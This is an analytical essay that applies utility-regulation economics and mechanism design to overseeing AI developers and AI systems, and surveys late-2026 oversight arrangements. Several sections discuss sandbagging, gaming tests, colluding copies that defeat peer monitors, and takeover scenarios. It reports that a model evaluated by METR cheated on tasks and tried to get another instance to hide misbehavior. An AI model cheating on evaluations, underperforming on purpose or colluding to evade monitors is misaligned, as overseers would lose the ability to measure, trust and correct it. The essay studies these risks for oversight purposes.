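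A regulator might also adapt the menu of contracts that Ofgem offered British electricity companies. Suppose a developer can choose between paying $10 million per incident and paying $12 million a year plus $4 million per incident. The first plan is cheaper if the developer expects one incident a year ($10 million versus $16 million), and the second is cheaper if it expects three ($24 million versus $30 million). The regulator can therefore infer from the choice whether the developer expects few or many incidents, and send more inspectors if it chooses the second plan. This could work for minor incidents that occur regularly and that the developer can't hide, but not for a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the developer owns.

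### Where oversight stood in December 2026

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page agreement. Each company committed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It does allow for its measures to become law later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

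The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The board committees will aim to hold their first compliance reviews by the same date. Each company still chooses its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to displease the company.

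Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, an overview of the new rules by the lawyer Tam. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Under Illinois's SB 315, independent auditors will check developers' compliance each year from 2028. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed mandatory audits, testing before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none of these bills had passed.

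The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and to test the models itself or appoint outside experts to test them. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can't prevent a developer from training a model in the United States or using it internally there.

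The table compares these arrangements, with the NRC added as a benchmark.

| Arrangement | What the overseer can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, records and staff, much as employees do | Nothing, but it can publish |
| Assessors at OpenAI | What OpenAI agrees to show them | Nothing |
| White House accord | What each company shows its auditor | Nothing |
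| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Evidence of compliance, once a year | An annual audit |
| European Union | Documents and the models themselves | Safety measures, withdrawal from the European market, fines |
| FINRA-style body (proposed) | Models up to 30 days before release | Nothing at first, later a test before release in the U.S. |
| FAA-style agency (proposed) | Whatever Congress specifies | A halt to unsafe models |
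| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The plant, its records and its staff | Repairs, fines, shutdown |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic provides the best information but gives METR no power to compel anything. The European Commission has much more power but no inspectors stationed at the developers. A government that combined METR's access with the Commission's power would have something close to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

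Federal law authorized FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that an AI version would also need a law, partly to protect the companies from accusations that they had formed a cartel. The Trump administration considered such a watchdog in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies have since pushed ahead with their own standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

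Experts disagree about how much a private body should do. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, argues that self-regulatory organizations should have a narrow role and public authorities should lead. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks the government currently lacks the capacity to detect the risks or judge the companies' safeguards. He asks whether the Constitution would allow a private body to fill the gap, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

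Hassabis wants the tests to cover every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. A foreign open-weight model is harder to regulate than a water company's pipes, which lie within the regulator's territory, because anybody with suitable hardware can copy the model and run it.

### Do the companies want rules that suit them?

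The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's proposal within a day. Stigler's work gives reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for its own regulation, because he expected established firms to seek rules that keep out newcomers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, told CNBC that a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone, according to Le360.

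Safety rules can protect large developers even when nobody intends it. If a round of tests costs $20 million, that is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Hassabis would exempt startups and academic systems, which would remove much of this burden. But a startup would face the full cost as soon as its model became good enough to challenge the leaders.

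A rule that the companies support can still be good for the public. A developer that wants to spend more on safety may fear losing customers to a rival that spends less, and a law that binds both would solve that problem. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies renewed their calls for stricter rules on November 30, pointing to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that had not met safety standards. Such pauses cost a company money if its rivals carry on, so its leaders can have a selfish reason to want a rule that also serves the public.

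Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving regulatory capture would require a critic to say what rule would serve the public better and show that the industry had moved policy away from it. The content of each proposal therefore matters more than who supports it. The agency Amodei proposes could block Anthropic's own models, which suggests that the proposal isn't meant only to protect Anthropic. A standards body that the leading developers create, fund and run without government oversight is easier to criticize, because they could set tests that their own models pass and that rivals find expensive.

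Doing nothing also favors the companies if they use the time to entrench themselves, as Narechania and Sitaraman fear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the design of a FINRA-style body will determine whether it works. Hassabis has proposed a board with a majority of independent experts. The public would be safer still if the government appointed that majority, if the law fixed the developers' contributions so they could not cut the budget after a critical report, and if inspectors had to wait before taking a job at a company they had inspected.

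## Can a regulator's methods control an AI system as they control a firm?

Fines, inspections and prudence reviews act on the company that develops an AI system. The company, as principal, must still get the system, its agent, to behave. Some of a regulator's methods also work on the system itself. An overseer, whether the developer or a public inspector, can limit what the system may do and examine it far more closely than a commission can examine a utility. Rewards and penalties are less dependable because they rest on assumptions about firms that may not hold for AI systems.

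A system can be described as wanting something even if it has no feelings. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that an AI system's preferences can be shorthand for choices that fit a stable aim. Economists describe a firm as maximizing profit in much the same sense.

### What regulators can assume about a firm

When regulators design incentives for a utility, they can usually count on five things:

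- The company wants money.
- The regulator knows that it wants money.
- The company can refuse terms that would lose it money.
- The regulator can verify results, such as spending and power cuts.
- The company can't overpower the regulator.

Price caps and menus of contracts reward a company by letting it keep money. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that this would work on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer might be able to train an agent to care about its own wealth and then pay it by results, but Kolt warns that this could make matters worse. An agent that manages a customer's savings has more reason to take some if it wants money for itself.

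An agent might instead respond to computing time, wider permissions or rewards in training. Suppose a developer can't tell how hard a job is, so it allots ten hours of computing time when the job needs only six. If the agent has aims of its own, it can collect an information rent by spending the other four hours on them.

Incentives are of little use when an agent fails for lack of skill. Kolt's example is a customer service agent that misstates a company's policies because the situation is unfamiliar, and a larger reward would not help it answer correctly.

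With the second assumption, that a utility seeks profit, Averch and Johnson could work out how it would respond to a limit on its return. Bergemann and colleagues instead assume that an AI system's aims are uncertain, because they emerge from training and its developer doesn't choose them directly. An overseer who is unsure of a system's aims can't easily predict how it will respond to a new rule.

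Because a utility can refuse a contract, the regulator must let it recover at least its costs. A developer doesn't need a model's consent to train or run it, so the developer seems to be in a stronger position than the regulator. But a model can decline a request or do the work badly, and an overseer may be unable to tell low effort from low ability. Some theorists still assume that the agent can refuse a contract. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) considers a principal and an agent who predict different consequences from the same actions. A principal who ignores this difference may offer a contract that the agent rejects.

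Some results are easier to verify than others. A computer program can be checked with tests, though these can mislead, while advice on a long legal dispute may take years to prove right or wrong.

The last assumption, that the overseer can enforce limits, matters most because the others are of little use without it. A water company can't move its pipes or defy the courts for long, whereas an AI agent works through computer networks. The break-in at Hugging Face was far from overpowering a government, but it shows that a developer can be wrong about whether the limits it sets will hold.

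### Does a more capable agent cost its principal more?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as company profits or fewer complaints to the police, while the things people care about get worse. Some systems also gain influence until people can no longer correct them. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that this scenario does not fit what economists have learned about agents.

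Hanson finds it plausible that losses from imperfect agents grow roughly in proportion to the value of their work. Suppose an agent that produces $100 of value costs its principal $10 through hidden information and poor effort. An agent that produces $200 would then cost about $20, and the principal would keep $180 instead of $90. The principal would be worse off with the more capable agent only if the loss jumped from $10 to more than $110. Hanson knew of no agency research that supported such a jump, let alone a catastrophe. Economists typically model agents as perfectly rational, which is as smart as an agent can be, and still find modest rents.

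He also imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run a kingdom. He argues it is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable helpers to choose from. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to show why.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied after consulting several economists who study contracts. They found that the models rarely include an agent more capable than its principal. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational side. Both sides are usually perfectly rational, so the modest rents are little evidence of what happens when one side is much smarter than the other.

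They also consider the models brittle, because a small change in the assumptions can completely change the best contract. A low rent in one setting is therefore weak evidence that rents will be low in another.

Carlier and Davidson's other main objection is that rents measure only part of the danger. Suppose a bodyguard saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer. The models' measure of rents would include the wages but not the shooting. Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't require unusually high rents. Its AI systems earn ordinary rents and cause harm later, when they use the influence they have accumulated. Hanson's young monarch faces a similar risk, since guards have killed their kings.

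Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, gives the example of a machine asked to reverse ocean acidification, which it does with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An economist could model a principal who overlooks that possibility, but the model would predict disaster only because the economist had built it in. Carlier and Davidson therefore doubt that economists would learn much from such models.

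Hanson disagreed, saying that real principals overlook things all the time and that economists built their models to explain real relationships. He argued that if leaving out the unforeseen made the models fail, critics could show this by building better ones. He added that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand.

Hanson has a good case against the idea that intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous. His evidence is much weaker where nobody can enforce the contract, because nearly all the models assume that somebody can. Carlier and Davidson think enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if people can use powerful AI systems to enforce the rules. They also expect people to stop using AI agents whose contracts they can't enforce, although people might not notice the problem in time.

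Some of Hanson's own evidence also gives reason to worry about a dominant system. He lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including having few substitutes and being able to coordinate easily. A dominant AI system has no close substitute, and its developer may run thousands of copies that can exchange messages.

### Contracts and rewards with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the rewards a developer specifies for an AI system to the terms of a contract, which may not cover events that nobody foresaw. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, for example, may not mention a hurricane that destroys the crop. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that earned them and never finished the race. A utility exploits a similar gap between what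 a rule rewards and what the regulator wants when it builds a plant even though contracting for the supply would cost less.

Some gaps in contracts and AI rewards exist because nobody can think of every circumstance, or because describing them all would take too much work. Others involve things that a court can't verify or that AI developers don't know how to turn into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flawed rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should plan for them as economists plan for incomplete contracts.

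A developer sets an AI system's goal and can change it, whereas an employee already has his own aims. This apparent advantage over an employer is limited, because once training has begun with a flawed reward, the system may score well on that reward while harming the developer's interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that an advanced system might predict that its developer was about to rewrite the reward, and withhold information to keep the old one.

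Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because courts and customs supply the missing terms. In Williamson's account, a utility commission does something similar by adjusting a company's terms as circumstances change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps the way people do, by drawing on the laws and customs around them. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework. The 2026 paper treats a language model as the agent and tries to calculate good rewards for it.

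### What mechanism design can prove

Baron and Myerson's plan and Laffont and Tirole's menu belong to mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired result. Bergemann and colleagues extend mechanism design to agents whose aims and abilities are both unknown. They find an AI system easier to control than a firm in one respect, because rewarding it can be free.

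In the waterworks example, the government tolerated some waste because the firm's rent had to come out of taxes. A developer can make a training reward as large as it likes, because the reward is just a number. With two or more agents, an overseer can score each agent's report against the others'. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, an honest report earns an average of two-ninths of a point more than a false one. If lying would otherwise gain an agent 10 points, the overseer can multiply every score by 50, so that a false report loses the agent about 11 points on average.

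Scoring of this kind can provably get the agents to carry out any plan they are capable of. The proof assumes that the overseer knows what each type of agent expects the others to report, and can detect and forbid departures from the plan. It also assumes that the agent wants the reward. If training has produced a system with some other aim, multiplying the score by 50 may not change what it does.

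Bergemann and colleagues also study a weak monitor that oversees a stronger model. Suppose the right amount to spend on an order is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The stronger model knows the right amount but always prefers to spend $200 more, and the damage grows with the square of the error. The monitor knows the model prefers to overspend by $200 but doesn't know the right amount.

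If the monitor can only approve or reject the model's work, it approves, and the model overspends by $200 every time. If it can set a spending limit, the best limit is $800, which reduces the average damage by 27 percent. If it can change the model's reward, it can eliminate the error by imposing a penalty for each dollar spent that exactly offsets the bias. Bergemann and colleagues construct a set of rewards that works even when the monitor has a hidden bias of its own. But the monitor has to know how biased the stronger model is, which may be the hardest part. It could perhaps learn this by reading the model's reasoning.

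The results depend heavily on what the overseer can measure. Rewards are useless to an overseer who can measure neither the agent's actions nor the circumstances, but an overseer who can measure both exactly can use them to obtain the ideal action every time.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) works in Laffont and Tirole's tradition but removes payments. The overseer can only score an agent's stated confidence against what happens and decide whether to approve its actions. Tian's *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) considers a relationship that lasts for many periods and separates what an agent can do from what the overseer authorizes it to do. Future authorization can then serve as a reward. For example, an agent that works carefully this month could get access to a payment system next month.

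Tian identifies three costs for the overseer. The first is the familiar information rent. The second arises because the overseer may be able to catch an agent that claims an ability it lacks, but not one that hides an ability it has. The third is getting the agent to follow instructions when nobody can see what it does. In one version of the model, restrictions that address hidden information ease over time as the agent's initial traits become less relevant, but those that address hidden actions may remain. This somewhat supports granting autonomy in stages, as long as the overseer can enforce each stage.

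*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is rational to hand over every possible decision only if the agent's values are almost the same as the principal's. Delegating particular tasks can be worthwhile even when their values differ much more, just as people hire financial advisers whose fees they dislike. A utility commission delegates a narrow task to a company, but relying on a dominant general-purpose AI system for most decisions would be closer to delegating everything, which requires closer agreement in values.

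Most of these papers don't fill the gap that Carlier and Davidson found. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* assumes that the principal knows how the world works and that only the agent may be mistaken. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides are perfectly rational. Bergemann and colleagues' weak monitor is closer to the situation people may face, but a human who makes no mistakes still designs the rules.

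### What an overseer can inspect

An overseer with full access to an AI system has sources of evidence that a utility commission lacks. It can read every parameter in the model, and it can save a copy and rerun it from the same starting point with one detail changed to see what difference that makes. A commission cannot rerun a utility's last year with a different allowed return.

Repeated trials can also expose rare behavior. If a model misuses a customer's password in one task out of a thousand, 3,000 independent trials have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it at least once. This holds only if the trials resemble real use, and models can behave differently when they recognize a test.

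A regulator who can read a model's parameters may still not understand them. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the parameters work together in ways that are hard to reconstruct. An auditor can usually find out what a payment in a utility's accounts was for, but no comparable record explains what a single parameter in a model does.

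A model's explanation of its decision may not help much, because the model may have produced it after the fact. Developers can read the text that many models write while they work through a problem, but Rauba and colleagues warn that future models may do more of this reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read. An AI agent that assigns work to other agents may also not have all the information they have. Rauba and colleagues therefore describe adverse selection and moral hazard, the same two problems that regulators face with utilities.

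Kolt notes that speed and scale add to the difficulty. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and an inspector can review 100, the inspector sees 1 percent of them. An AI monitor could review them all, but somebody would have to check the monitor.

### One model, three measurements

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had trouble verifying even a basic measure of ability, the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. On one, for example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way.

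The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

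Accounting rules can also produce very different figures for a utility, as Littlechild's review of electricity prices showed. But everyone knew what equipment the companies owned and disagreed only about its value, whereas METR could not be sure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do without cheating.

METR still judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. An overseer can sometimes make a useful decision without a precise measurement, though METR relied partly on information from the company under review.

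METR also found it reassuring that the model's misbehavior was so easy to see. OpenAI avoids training a model on its written reasoning, because this could teach it to conceal its intentions. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to evade monitoring. METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't show which is true, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

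### Doing badly on purpose

Developers often decide how much freedom to give a model after testing what it can do. If a low score brings more freedom, a capable model may gain by underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a model can conceal an ability but can't fake one it lacks, so a test score shows only the minimum a model can do.

They then ask when testing is worthwhile. As before, the orders should cost between $0 and $1,000. The overseer may be dealing with either of two equally likely models. The weaker one can't handle an order above $800, while the stronger one can handle any order. One model prefers to overspend by $100 and the other by $400. The table shows the best spending limits.

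| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model overspends more, overseer knows which it has | $800 | $600 |
| Stronger model overspends more, overseer relies on a test | $708 | $708 |
| Stronger model overspends less, overseer relies on a test | $600 | $900 |

If the stronger model is the more biased one, it can fail the test on purpose to get the higher limit of $800. The overseer's best option is then to set one limit for both models, so the test is useless. If the stronger model is the less biased one, it can get the higher limit by passing the test, which the weaker model can't do. The overseer then does as well as it would with full information. The test is therefore useful only if more capable models have better aims, and whether they do is one of the things an overseer most needs to find out.

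Sandbagging resembles the ratchet effect, except that the AI system would face tighter limits rather than stricter targets, although this comparison is an inference from the two bodies of work. The remedy used for firms doesn't work well for AI systems. Ofgem could promise electricity companies that they would keep a saving for five years, because the delay in passing it on cost customers only money, but an overseer who learns that a model can help someone build a biological weapon can't safely promise to ignore it for five years. Tian's idea of rewarding good work with wider permissions may help with useful abilities, but it fails when the ability itself is dangerous.

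A similar problem could arise even if neither the model nor the developer intended it. If a developer repeatedly discards versions of a model that score high on a test of dangerous skills, it will keep versions that lack the skills, along with any that have them but don't show them in the test. The selection rule would produce this distortion, much as regulation can lead utilities to overbuild. The developer may also not look hard for hidden skills, since a low score lets it release the model sooner.

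### Can copies serve as yardsticks?

A dominant AI system would have no comparable rival, but an overseer might compare it with its own copies or earlier versions. This idea extrapolates from yardstick competition and peer scoring and is not an established method.

Copies of an AI system are cheap to make and perfectly comparable, which avoids the problem of comparing a water company in the mountains with others elsewhere. But copies also share faults. Ten independent monitors that each miss a fifth of harmful actions would all miss the same action only about once in ten million times, whereas ten copies of one monitor may all miss the same fifth.

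Copies may also cooperate. METR reports that OpenAI had incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehavior. Peer scoring doesn't rule out such cooperation. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no agent gains by lying while the others are honest, but the agents may also do well if they all tell the same lie. Utilities that collude can defeat a yardstick in the same way.

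An overseer could try to keep the copies from communicating, or use models with different training. Bergemann and colleagues show that two agents can discipline each other almost perfectly if they have opposite biases and the overseer knows how those biases are related, but copies of one model are more likely to be biased in the same direction.

An earlier version is a more independent yardstick, and people may have used it long enough to know its faults. If a new model improves at everything else but scores far below its predecessor on a test of dangerous skills, the overseer has good reason to suspect sandbagging. A higher score is less informative, because the new model might have been able to do better, and the overseer can't tell how much better by comparing it with an older, weaker model.
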